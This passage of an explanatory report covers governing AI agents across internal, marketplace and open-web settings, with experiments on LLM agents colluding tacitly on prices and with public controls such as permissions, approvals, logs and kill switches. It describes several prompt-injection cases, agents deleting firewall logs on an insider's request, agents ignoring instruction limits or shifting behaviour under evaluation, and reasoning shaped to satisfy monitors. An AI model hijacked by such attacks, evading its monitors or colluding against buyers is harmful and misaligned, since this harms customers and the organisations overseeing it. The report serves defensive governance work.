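An agent can move between tiers during a task. The security company Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. After such an attack, an agent that had been working under agreed rules would be taking messages from someone who had never agreed to those rules. Reid and colleagues recommend letting an agent connect only to services on an approved list, a restriction that its own organisation can enforce.

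The report describes possible failures and controls but does not test them, and its evidence is weaker for the later tiers. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry practitioners in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents, even internally. The retailer Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers still negotiate through people. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material on open environments explores what could happen.

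### One purchasing agent in three tiers

In one of the report's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiations, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, then closes a deal above the new limit, at, say, $18,000.

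If the seller is a warehouse in the same company, this is mainly a bookkeeping problem. A manager can cancel the order and return the money to the right budget. Engineers can read both agents' logs, make the purchasing agent check its limit before every order, and run the two agents together to test the fix.

Reid and colleagues set their example in an online marketplace, where the seller is another company that may already have shipped the servers or turned away other buyers. The purchaser now depends on the marketplace's dispute procedure. The marketplace could have reduced the risk by making both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format and by adding a cooling-off period before the sale became final. The purchaser could also have required a person to approve the final price, though this would have slowed the deal.

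On the open web, the agent might find a seller through a public directory and compare its servers with others using a tool from the same directory. Perhaps nobody has checked the seller or the tool. The seller's hundred good reviews could all come from identities that one agent registered, which is known as a Sybil attack. The seller's messages could also contain hidden instructions, which is known as prompt injection. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts at prompt injection in 72 hours.

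| After the mistaken purchase, can the company... | Own warehouse | Marketplace | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancel the deal alone? | Yes | Only if the rules allow it | No |
| read the seller's agent's records? | Yes | Only what members share | No |
| test both agents together? | Yes | If the marketplace provides a place to do so | Only with an imitation of the seller |
| find out who runs the seller's agent? | Yes | Yes, if the marketplace checks its members | Perhaps not |

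The company might have a legal claim against a dishonest seller in the last column, but it would first have to find out who the seller was.

Reid and colleagues describe two ways for a company to use an agent in open environments. The company can restrict the agent severely, for instance by letting it collect quotes while staff check the sellers and place the orders. Or it can give the agent more freedom but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, and verify that they do. The second option depends on shared registers and reputation systems that are still largely immature. Some of this infrastructure exists for consumer payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase. Restricting the agent is more realistic for a company that wants to buy servers now.

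### High prices without a faulty agent

The purchasing agent made a mistake that its owner could have prevented. Agents can also harm people outside the transaction while doing exactly what their owners asked. Suppose two sellers in the marketplace each use an agent to set prices and tell it to earn as much as possible.

Suppose two competing sellers each use an agent to set prices. If both agents charge a high price, each seller earns $100 a day. If one undercuts the other, its seller earns $150 that day, but the rival matches the lower price the next day and each seller then earns $60 a day. Over ten days, a seller whose price stays high earns $1,000 (10 × 100), while one that undercuts earns $690 (150 + 9 × 60). An agent that expects its rival to retaliate therefore has a reason not to compete, even if the two never exchange a message. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it means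 buyers pay higher prices.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether agents built on LLMs would collude on prices. In a simulated market, two competing firms each had a separate agent set their prices over many rounds. After each round, each agent received both firms' prices and the demand for its own product, but never the formula that determined demand.

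Each agent had instructions, in everyday language, to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not suggest colluding, punishing a rival or avoiding price wars, and did not mention that the rival was a computer. The agents could influence each other only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues compared the results with two benchmarks. The lower is the competitive outcome of a single round, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own price. The upper is the total profit a monopolist controlling both firms would make. The agents quickly and consistently reached prices and profits well above the lower benchmark.

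Prices were above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions, which differed by a few lines. One version mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The other repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and it led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A company could therefore raise its customers' prices by adding a sentence that looks harmless to a lawyer.

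The agents often mentioned price wars in their written reasoning. To test whether this affected their decisions, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage from another run in favour of avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than without the replacement. This is better evidence than the agents' explanations alone, because the experimenters changed the reasoning and measured the effect. It shows that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices, though other causes may have too.

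In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and when demand varies at random or the two firms use different pricing agents. They found similar behaviour in auctions.

### From the experiment to real markets

The experiment shows that LLM agents can arrive at high prices without anyone asking them to, but not how often this happens in shops or how much customers overpay. The main results come from a market with two sellers, where demand followed a formula. Real markets may have dozens of sellers, new competitors that enter when prices rise, and managers who overrule the software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most research on algorithmic collusion covers two sellers, although both economic theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion becomes harder with more sellers.

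Some evidence comes from real markets, but it concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that margins at German petrol stations rose after two local competitors both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Reid and colleagues put the increase at roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors. None of these stations used an LLM, so the finding supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be for newer agents. According to Fish and colleagues, some companies have already adopted generative AI tools for pricing, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic.

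Collusion is difficult to control because the organisation that runs the agent benefits from it. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to require every seller to check its agents' reasoning for plans to keep prices high. The marketplace would also look for prices that rise together and suspend the agents responsible.

Both checks have weaknesses. Two sellers may raise their prices on the same day because their supplier did, so matching prices do not prove collusion. An agent's reasoning can also be misleading, especially if its developer has trained it to satisfy the monitor. Restricting agents to fixed message formats would not have helped in the experiment, because the agents exchanged no messages. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale might also gain from high prices, which gives it less reason to check for collusion. On the open web, there is no intermediary between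 the sellers to run these checks.

Buyers' agents could also destabilise a market. If thousands of them react to the same small discount, one energy supplier might gain so many customers overnight that it raises its price to cope, then loses them all to the next supplier. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. They give no example with LLM agents, but cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that temporarily cut the value of US shares by roughly $1 trillion.

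### What protocols and verifiable identity would add

Organisations whose agents use a common protocol, such as Agent2Agent, can also agree on a format for orders. Software can then reject an order that lacks a price or a delivery date before either agent acts on it.

Agents of different organisations can interpret the same message differently even when they use a shared format. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, an order for coffee contains the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent is ordering 18 bags for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates for 3 July. The message is complete and correctly formatted, so no software rejects it. The companies would have to agree on what each field means as well as on the format.

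Verifiable identity would let the seller check which company an agent acts for. This would help settle disputes, particularly if each company also signed the records of its agents' actions. A digital signature would show that the company had committed itself to a record and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the record was true.

Knowing who owns each agent would also make Sybil attacks harder, because a reputation system could count a hundred reviews from one owner's agents as a single opinion. This is plausibly needed, since Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents but security researchers could identify only around 17,000 people behind them. That does not show that most of the agents were fraudulent, because one person can legitimately run several.

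According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for such identities are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. They draw a comparison with Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it hosts, but it has little incentive to issue one to an OpenClaw agent on someone's home computer.

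Withdrawing an identity is also difficult because, without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems get around this by making credentials expire quickly, which suits a short purchase better than an agent that runs for months. The mistaken server order could happen again if the purchasing agent carried a credential with a $20,000 limit and a seller accepted it days after the company had lowered the limit.

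Verifying agents' identities would not remove conflicts between their goals. The pricing agents in the experiment could all have had valid credentials and still kept prices high. A protocol also transmits dishonest offers as reliably as honest ones.

Knowing who owns an agent would not settle liability either. In the server example, everyone knows which company owns the purchasing agent. The dispute is over whether a purchase binds the company once the company has withdrawn authority for it, and the answer depends on contract law and the marketplace's terms. Responsibility is harder to assign when harm results from many reasonable actions by different agents, because no single action is decisive. Reid and colleagues leave these questions to lawyers and regulators.

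Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who told a competition law conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He was warning companies that do not understand their own pricing technology. His remark does not settle how a court would treat high prices that two agents reached without any agreement between their owners.

### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

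NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme for AI agents on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the programme into three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST wants to encourage companies to adopt agents and to secure US leadership in the technology, as well as to make agents safer.

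NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes plans to look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. NIST is also studying how agents can prove their identity to people and to other agents. The US National Science Foundation is funding work on the security of open-source protocols.

The initiative began with consultations. The January request for views on agent security stayed open until 9 March, and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory invited comments until 2 April on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation. Identity and authorisation are separate problems. In the server order, for example, the seller could know whose agent it was dealing with and still not know that the agent's spending limit had changed. NIST also planned meetings from April on what holds back adoption in particular sectors, and promised research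 and guidelines in the following months.

This work could help with one of the gaps that Reid and colleagues identify in the federated tier, where a company using Microsoft's agent software may struggle to verify an agent built with Google's. It is less clear whether the work would close the gap in open environments, which lack an issuer that everyone trusts. NIST's plans in February did not include one. Sellers with the most to hide would also not adopt voluntary standards, although a company could refuse to deal with any agent that had no verifiable identity.

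### Whether standards should start with single agents

In *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, reports a recommendation that standards for the security of multi-agent systems "should start with single-agent governance". The recommendation also calls for early consideration of unforeseen interactions between agents.

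There are practical reasons to start with single agents. The ITU report suggests that organisations collect basic facts about each agent, much as Prakash and colleagues propose for hospitals. A company that lacks these facts about its own agents cannot give them to a trading partner, so a shared identity system would have little information to use. Better single agents also make fewer mistakes for other agents to pass on. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment with three agents that planned, carried out and checked a task. In that experiment, a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure. They also treat controls on single agents as the starting point for every tier.

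But even a perfect standard for single agents would not prevent every failure. The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment, for example, all followed their instructions. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists secret collusion among the new risks that appear when agents interact, along with self-replicating "agent worms" that spread from one application to another.

The ITU's order is therefore a sensible guide to which requirements to write first, but it doesn't justify postponing the rest until single agents are safe. Reid and colleagues argue that shared identity systems, emergency stops and monitoring across many agents are cheaper to build while these markets are still forming, and may be impossible to add later. A standard for single agents could require the purchasing agent to check its spending limit before every order. But detecting that two sellers' agents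 have stopped competing requires someone who can see both sellers' prices, and a marketplace has to build that access into its systems and terms.

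## Controls recommended for every type of agent

An organisation can already control much about its own agents, although some failures between agents need shared rules that do not exist yet. Public bodies recommend largely the same controls whether an agent is general-purpose, specialist or part of a multi-agent system. Three documents set out these controls in detail: the joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies, IMDA's framework, and the DTA's addendum for Australian Government agencies.

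Guidance documents differ on how much to entrust to agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive process of little value instead of giving it to an agent. IMDA, by contrast, presents a case study of an agent that runs a company's monthly payroll.

As an example, an imaginary Australian government agency has three systems. Its office assistant is a general-purpose agent that operates a staff member's computer. Its licence agent is a specialist that renews fishing licences. In its grants system, one agent reads applications, another checks applicants' eligibility and a third prepares payments.

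### Eight controls in three documents

The table's first two columns of recommendations contain only advice. The codes in the last column refer to the addendum's statements and criteria.

| Control | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | IMDA | DTA, for Australian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Minimum access for each task | Minimum tools and data for each task | Required (AGT.3.3); limits on each tool recommended (AGT.3.5, AGT.7.1) |
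| Separate identity | Own keys or certificates for each agent | Unique identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent | Required (AGT.3.3) |
| Approval before serious or irreversible acts | Yes | Yes | Human oversight required (AGT.1.2); approvals for high-impact tools recommended (AGT.3.5) |
| Testing | Yes, throughout development and use | Yes, before and after deployment | Required (AGT.6) |
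| Logs | Yes, out of the agents' reach | Yes, with no way to delete failures | Audit logs recommended (AGT.7.1); notes to some required criteria also mention records |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Required (AGT.8.1); a central "control tower" recommended (AGT.8.2) |
| Stop and undo | Interruption and rollback | Ways to take agents offline, with a fallback | Fail-safes required (AGT.3.4); notes mention kill switches and rollback |
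| Removal at end of life | No separate section, but expiring credentials and registry checks | Removal of identities no longer needed | Required (criterion 147 of the general standard) |

In the general standard that the addendum extends, the DTA defines a "required" criterion as one that an agency must satisfy to meet the standard. This definition does not itself oblige an agency to adopt the standard. According to Australian Government Architecture's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, the government's general AI policy is mandatory for non-corporate departments and agencies. But ACS (2025), the professional association for Australia's technology workers, reports that this policy only "strongly recommends" adopting the technical standard. The required criteria are therefore binding in practice for an agency that follows the standard, and the DTA expects agencies that use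 AI agents to follow it.

The eight statements contain 25 criteria, 14 under "must" and 11 under "should". Every criterion on testing is a "must", while every criterion on managing memory and choosing tools is a "should". One odd result is that an agency must test how well its agents use their memory, but the DTA only recommends that it decide how long to keep the stored information.

The details of each criterion carry less weight than its heading. The DTA says in the general standard that explanatory notes are not mandatory unless it specifies otherwise. The addendum's criteria mention kill switches only in the list under AGT.3.4, whose heading calls for "self-correction mechanisms, fail-safes, and feedback loops". If the list counts as explanatory notes, an agency could arguably comply with automatic rollbacks and no kill switch. The DTA probably did not intend this, because its introduction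 to the addendum recommends kill switches for halting agents quickly.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

The joint guidance advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeats this advice in its July 2026 edition. To limit an agent's permissions, an organisation lists the tasks it wants done, works out which tools and data each task needs, and blocks everything else. The licence agent needs to read and update the licence register and email licence holders, but not to delete records or open staff files.

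This is much harder for the office assistant, because nobody knows in advance what staff will ask it to do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend making access temporary, with credentials that expire when a job is complete and extra rights for a subtask that end when the subtask does. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That stops a junior employee from reading the director's files through the assistant, but the director's own assistant could still reach a great deal.

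In the grants system, the agency can separate the reading agent's permissions from the payment agent's, as the retailer could for its invoices. This works only if the agents cannot pass their permissions to one another. The cyber security agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They would allow agents to delegate tasks without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

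The timing of permission checks also matters, as the mistaken server order showed. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company checks a customer support agent's access only at start-up. An attacker then takes over a scheduling component that the company never reviewed properly. Because the agent still relies on the start-up check, the attacker can use the agent to manage customers' accounts and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking access before every request could have stopped the attacker at the first account.

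### Limits in software and limits in instructions

Another of the joint guidance's scenarios involves an agent that installs security updates. The company has given it permission to change files almost anywhere on its devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update to every device and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying the evidence in the logs.

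If the company had removed the agent's permission to change the log files, the request would have failed even if the model had tried to carry it out. Writing "never delete logs" in the agent's instructions might also have worked, but only if the model followed the rule every time, however cleverly someone phrased the request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives.

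IMDA also prefers software limits because they are more consistent than instructions, which tend to vary from user to user. It recommends using software to enforce procedures too. For example, if the licence agent must check a person's identity before it renews a licence, the agency can have the software lock the renewal function until the check is complete.

The payroll agent in IMDA's framework takes this approach further than most. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses it to process its own payroll:

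1. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential. It specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the rates for government contributions, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer.
2. Salaries and bank details stay inside a protected part of the hardware. The agent receives only reference codes and the reasons why the system has flagged a claim.
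3. The hardware compares every action with the credential and blocks anything outside it.
4. A log that reveals tampering records each step, including the blocked ones.

A hidden instruction cannot make this agent reveal a salary, because the agent never receives one. The agent can still make mistakes within its limits. If base salaries came to $500,000 and the director allowed a margin of 10%, a mistaken extra $30,000 would fit under the ceiling unless it broke another rule. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, and the case study contains no independent test of it.

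How well a software limit works depends on the rule it applies. For example, a developer using Tencent's coding agent might approve a type of command that downloads documentation from a website. A later command could begin the same way but also write a file to the computer. A rule based only on the beginning of the command would allow it, which is why Tencent added its check for suspicious commands.

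Some limits are also hard to express as fixed rules. No list of banned words can identify every misleading email, and IMDA accepts that another model may be the best way to detect harmful content. Instructions remain useful for tone, priorities and unusual cases. The DTA recommends managing instructions like software, by logging and approving each version and keeping the old one in case the new one performs worse.

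The company Stability Solutions combines both kinds of limit in Howard, an agent that answers questions from outsiders. Employees screen messages before Howard receives them, and instructions tell it not to reveal confidential information. Howard also has its own memory, so even if it ignored those instructions, it could reveal only what was stored there. But the company's internal agents choose what goes into that memory, and they could include a trade secret by mistake.

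Software limits are easiest to write for the licence agent, which uses a few known functions. The office assistant can click on anything on its screen, so blocking one tool may achieve little if a website offers the same function. The agency would do better to give the assistant a restricted user account and a list of permitted sites. In the grants system, messages between agents also need limits. IMDA recommends fixed formats instead of free text, which leaves less room for one agent to pass a hidden instruction to another.

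### Giving each agent its own identity

If all three grants agents shared one password, the agency could not tell which of them had changed a record, and anyone who stole the password could impersonate any of them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore want each agent to have its own cryptographic key or certificate. A central registry records each agent's identity and role, and other systems reject any agent or key not listed in it.

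IMDA also recommends that each agent's identity be traceable to someone responsible for it. For the licence agent, this could be the head of the licensing team. The office assistant acts for many people, so its logs should record whose request it was acting on each time. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't handle this well, because their designers usually assumed each account belonged to one person.

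A separate identity shows which agent acted, but the organisation also needs a record of who or what prompted it. Without that record, an accurate log can still mislead. In an example from the joint guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. Every log entry shows a trusted agent doing something it has permission to do. Security specialists call an agent in this position a "confused deputy", because someone with less authority has tricked it into acting for them.

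In multi-agent systems, some agents create others while they work. If the eligibility agent created ten temporary agents to check ten applications and they all used its identity, staff could not trace an error to the agent that made it. Giving each temporary agent its own short-lived identity would solve this, but IMDA says today's systems handle such chains of delegation poorly.

### Approval by a person

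In an approval step, the software holds an action the agent proposes, such as a payment, until a person approves, changes or rejects it. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as normal. If nobody is available to decide, the software should refuse the action.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that the people who design or run the system must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, a persuasive message could convince it that a large payment was routine.

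Australia's addendum is less strict on this point. The DTA requires human oversight but accepts either "human-in-the-loop", where a person takes part in the process, or "human-on-the-loop", where the system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. The second is reasonable for fishing licences, because staff can correct a wrong renewal date the next day. It may not be enough for a grant payment, because the money could be gone before anyone reacts.

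The licence agent's list of actions that need approval can be short and specific, such as every refusal and refund. The office assistant needs broader categories, such as anything that deletes files, spends money or sends information outside the agency. In the grants system, the last step before a payment is an obvious place for approval, but a reviewer who receives only a name and an amount cannot tell whether the eligibility agent made a mistake, so the request would have to include the relevant part of the application and the reason for the decision.

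To reduce the work for people, the cyber security agencies suggest having several agents approve moderately important actions and adding a human for the most serious ones. Using several agents could catch random errors, but agents that run on the same model may share a blind spot, as in the Gradient Institute's example of five fraud-detection agents that all missed the same scheme.

IMDA warns of automation bias among human reviewers, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well for a while. It recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long each review takes. An employee who approves 300 renewals in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, probably too little time to read the file.

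The rejection rate is harder to interpret. If staff reject 1% of proposals, the agent may be very good or the staff may have stopped paying attention. The test that Hsu and colleagues proposed for banks, in which the system occasionally inserts a harmless error, would help distinguish the two. Neither IMDA's chapter on oversight nor the joint guidance contains figures on how many of an agent's mistakes reviewers catch. The case for human approval is plausible, but these documents support it with reasoning and company practice, not measurements.

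Practice at Tencent and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, suggests that asking for approval less often can help. Tencent's coding agent can read files without permission but needs approval to edit them, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. GovTech found that constant requests burdened its developers, and it now lets them run coding agents in a sandbox, where the agents can carry out some commands without asking. This replaces some approvals with containment, which is a good exchange as long as the agents can't escape the sandbox.

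### Tests, and what they have found

A test of an agent has to cover the steps it takes as well as its final answer. IMDA suggests checking whether the agent completes its task, follows the organisation's procedures, chooses the right tools with the right inputs, and copes with errors. Testers should repeat each test because an agent may respond differently the next time. The DTA requires agencies to test how agents handle unexpected situations and how they interact with their tools, surroundings and memory.

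The agency could test the licence agent on several hundred old applications whose correct results it already knows, and count how often the agent reaches the same result. No set of test cases could cover everything the office assistant might do, so testers would have to sample common tasks and concentrate on actions that could cause serious harm. Testers need to run the grants agents both separately and together, and include a test in which an attacker controls the reading agent.

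Google and three Singapore public bodies tested computer-use agents on possible government tasks. In one test, an agent helped people apply for social assistance and had to leave out personal details that the application did not need. IMDA reports that the agent included such details in a significant number of cases. According to the logs, it did so sometimes because it considered the details relevant and sometimes because it assumed that it had to pass on everything it had received.

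The same project tested prompt injection. One agent's job was to check the safety of other companies' chatbots, so the testers built a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies. The agent sometimes visited web addresses that the chatbot told it to open. A list of permitted websites would have blocked this. IMDA's summary doesn't include the attack's success rate.

In another test in IMDA's framework, the consultancy Knovel examined permissions in an agentic system that answers business questions for staff at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about four areas of the business. They compared the answers with those that authorised staff received. They also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the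 rest. An organisation could use this method for almost any agent that serves people with different access rights.

Attackers adapt, so a good test result is hard to interpret. In a test that NIST reported in January 2025, the success rate of attacks on an agent rose from 11% to 81% after the testers developed new attacks. That agent is long out of date, and the figures should not be applied to current agents, but an agent that resists every familiar attack may still fail against a new one.

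*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates a related problem with published results for GPT-4-0314, a language model from 2023. Testers placed an email address in the model's input. The model never disclosed it when given no example to imitate, but did so 51% of the time after one example of a model disclosing personal data and 84% of the time after three.

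The average of the three results is 45%, which hides both the perfect score and the worst one. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore grade a system by its worst result, and this model received an E, the lowest grade. They work for the audit company Eticas, which has an interest in promoting its method, but their argument is convincing because an attacker will use the method that works best. The test involved a model without tools, so it does not measure how often an agent would leak data, but it suggests that a model's refusal is weak protection for information the agent does not need.

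The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that current tests may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Tests can therefore reveal weaknesses, but passing them does not prove that an agent is safe.

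### Logs and monitoring

A useful log shows what someone asked for, which tools the agent used, what each tool returned, and who approved the action. The agent must not be able to alter the log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend running agents in an environment without write access to the logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

The DTA suggests prompting the model to think step by step and recording its reasoning as part of the explanation of a decision. IMDA warns that this reasoning can be unfaithful to how the model reached its decision, so an agency following the DTA's advice should treat it as a source of clues and rely on what the tools and databases show. The cyber security agencies suggest comparing what an agent said it would do with what it did, and raising an alarm when they differ.

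Monitoring means watching these records while the agent works. The DTA requires it for individual agents and for the system as a whole. An agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone reads a log, so software has to do most of the monitoring. IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. For example, staff might review a minor alert at the end of the day, while a serious one would pause the agent until someone reviewed it.

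The licence agent is fairly easy to monitor because its work is repetitive. If it normally renews 40 licences an hour and suddenly renews 4,000, something is wrong. The office assistant has no such pattern, since it might write letters one day and delete old files the next. Alerts for specific events, such as repeated attempts to open a restricted folder, would be more useful for the assistant.

For the grants system, the agency has to connect the records of several agents. The joint guidance describes agents that approve payments together and produce a wrong result, but nobody can tell which one caused it because each agent logged only its own part. Giving each application a reference number that every agent records would let staff follow it from the first agent to the last. The DTA also recommends a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running, what they cost and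 whether they follow the rules.

More logging can create problems. The cyber security agencies point out that agents' logs are often huge and repetitive, which makes the important entries harder to find. Logs can also contain personal data that needs protection, so they need their own access limits.

### Stopping, undoing and removing an agent

A kill switch has to work without the agent's cooperation. The office assistant's model could ignore an instruction to stop, but ending the assistant's processes and cancelling its credentials would still stop it. The DTA advises agencies to set technical requirements for kill switches and to connect them to operational controls, so that the person on duty has a working switch.

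If the agency switched off the licence agent, staff would have to renew licences by hand. IMDA warns that they may no longer know how, because agents often take over the simple tasks that new employees learn from. It recommends giving staff enough training and practice to keep these skills.

When a system has several agents, the order in which they are stopped matters. If the agency stopped only the eligibility agent, the payment agent might continue to process decisions already waiting, including the wrong ones. It would be safer to stop payments first and then look for the faulty agent.

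"Rollback" can mean restoring an earlier version of an agent or undoing what the agent has done. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one that worked. This does not undo the agent's actions. To correct 200 wrong licence records, the agency would also need a copy of the register from before the mistake. Restoring a copy cannot recall an email or reverse a completed payment, so these actions need approval beforehand.

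When an agency retires an agent, it has to remove everything that would let the agent act again. The DTA includes this in its existing rules for shutting down AI systems, and the addendum's notes cover the agent's processes, data, memory, tools and logs. The DTA also recommends capturing all the information that agencies need for their records, so the agency would have to archive the relevant parts of the logs before removing them.

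The joint guidance has no section on removing agents, but two of its recommendations would help. It recommends credentials that expire, so a forgotten agent's credentials cannot stay active for years. It also recommends that organisations regularly compare their registry with the agents actually running. This check should find the licence agent if it is still running a year after the agency replaces it.

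The office assistant may leave traces on many computers and in many accounts, so it takes longer to remove than a specialist agent with one login. In the grants system, the agency also has to check what the other agents have kept. The payment agent might still hold information from the reading agent or accept messages that use the old agent's identity.

### What buyers can find out, and what frameworks leave out

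Many organisations buy their agents and can apply these controls only if the vendor provides the necessary information and settings. IMDA advises buyers to ask what an agent can do, how it handles data, and whether the product offers separate identities and logs of every tool request. If the answers are inadequate, the buyer can choose another product or keep sensitive data away from this one.

By default, the drug company MSD allows agents that come with its business software to work only inside the vendor's own product. A vendor has usually tested its agent there, but may not have tested how it acts in another company's system. The restriction limits the damage from anything the vendor has not disclosed, although MSD gives up some of the convenience of agents that work across products.

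The DTA holds agencies that adopt its standard accountable for meeting it, even if another company built the system. An agency may therefore be unable to show that it meets the standard if its vendor refuses to share logs.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues see a wider problem, which they call a "structural governance gap", because the major AI regulations were written before agents were widely used. They are right about the timing, but the regulations can still apply to agents. The EU AI Act, for instance, covers agents through its general definition of an AI system. The regulations lack more detailed guidance, such as how to test whether an agent uses its tools safely.

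Their other criticism, which applies more directly to the three documents compared here, is that almost all of the at least 74 classifications of AI risks they count name the risks without showing how to test a real system and judge the result. The DTA's testing criteria have a similar weakness because they include measuring how often an agency's agents succeed but don't specify what rate is good enough. If the grants agents sent 2% of payments to the wrong person, the agency would have to decide for itself whether to switch them off.

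Eticas offers only a partial solution. It has published 32 of the 70 detailed risk categories in its classification as established. It has disclosed its full method, including the thresholds for each grade, for the example of leaked personal data, but it keeps the thresholds for its other tests private. Outsiders can therefore check how Eticas reached its grade for leaked personal data, but not whether its other grades are equally well founded.
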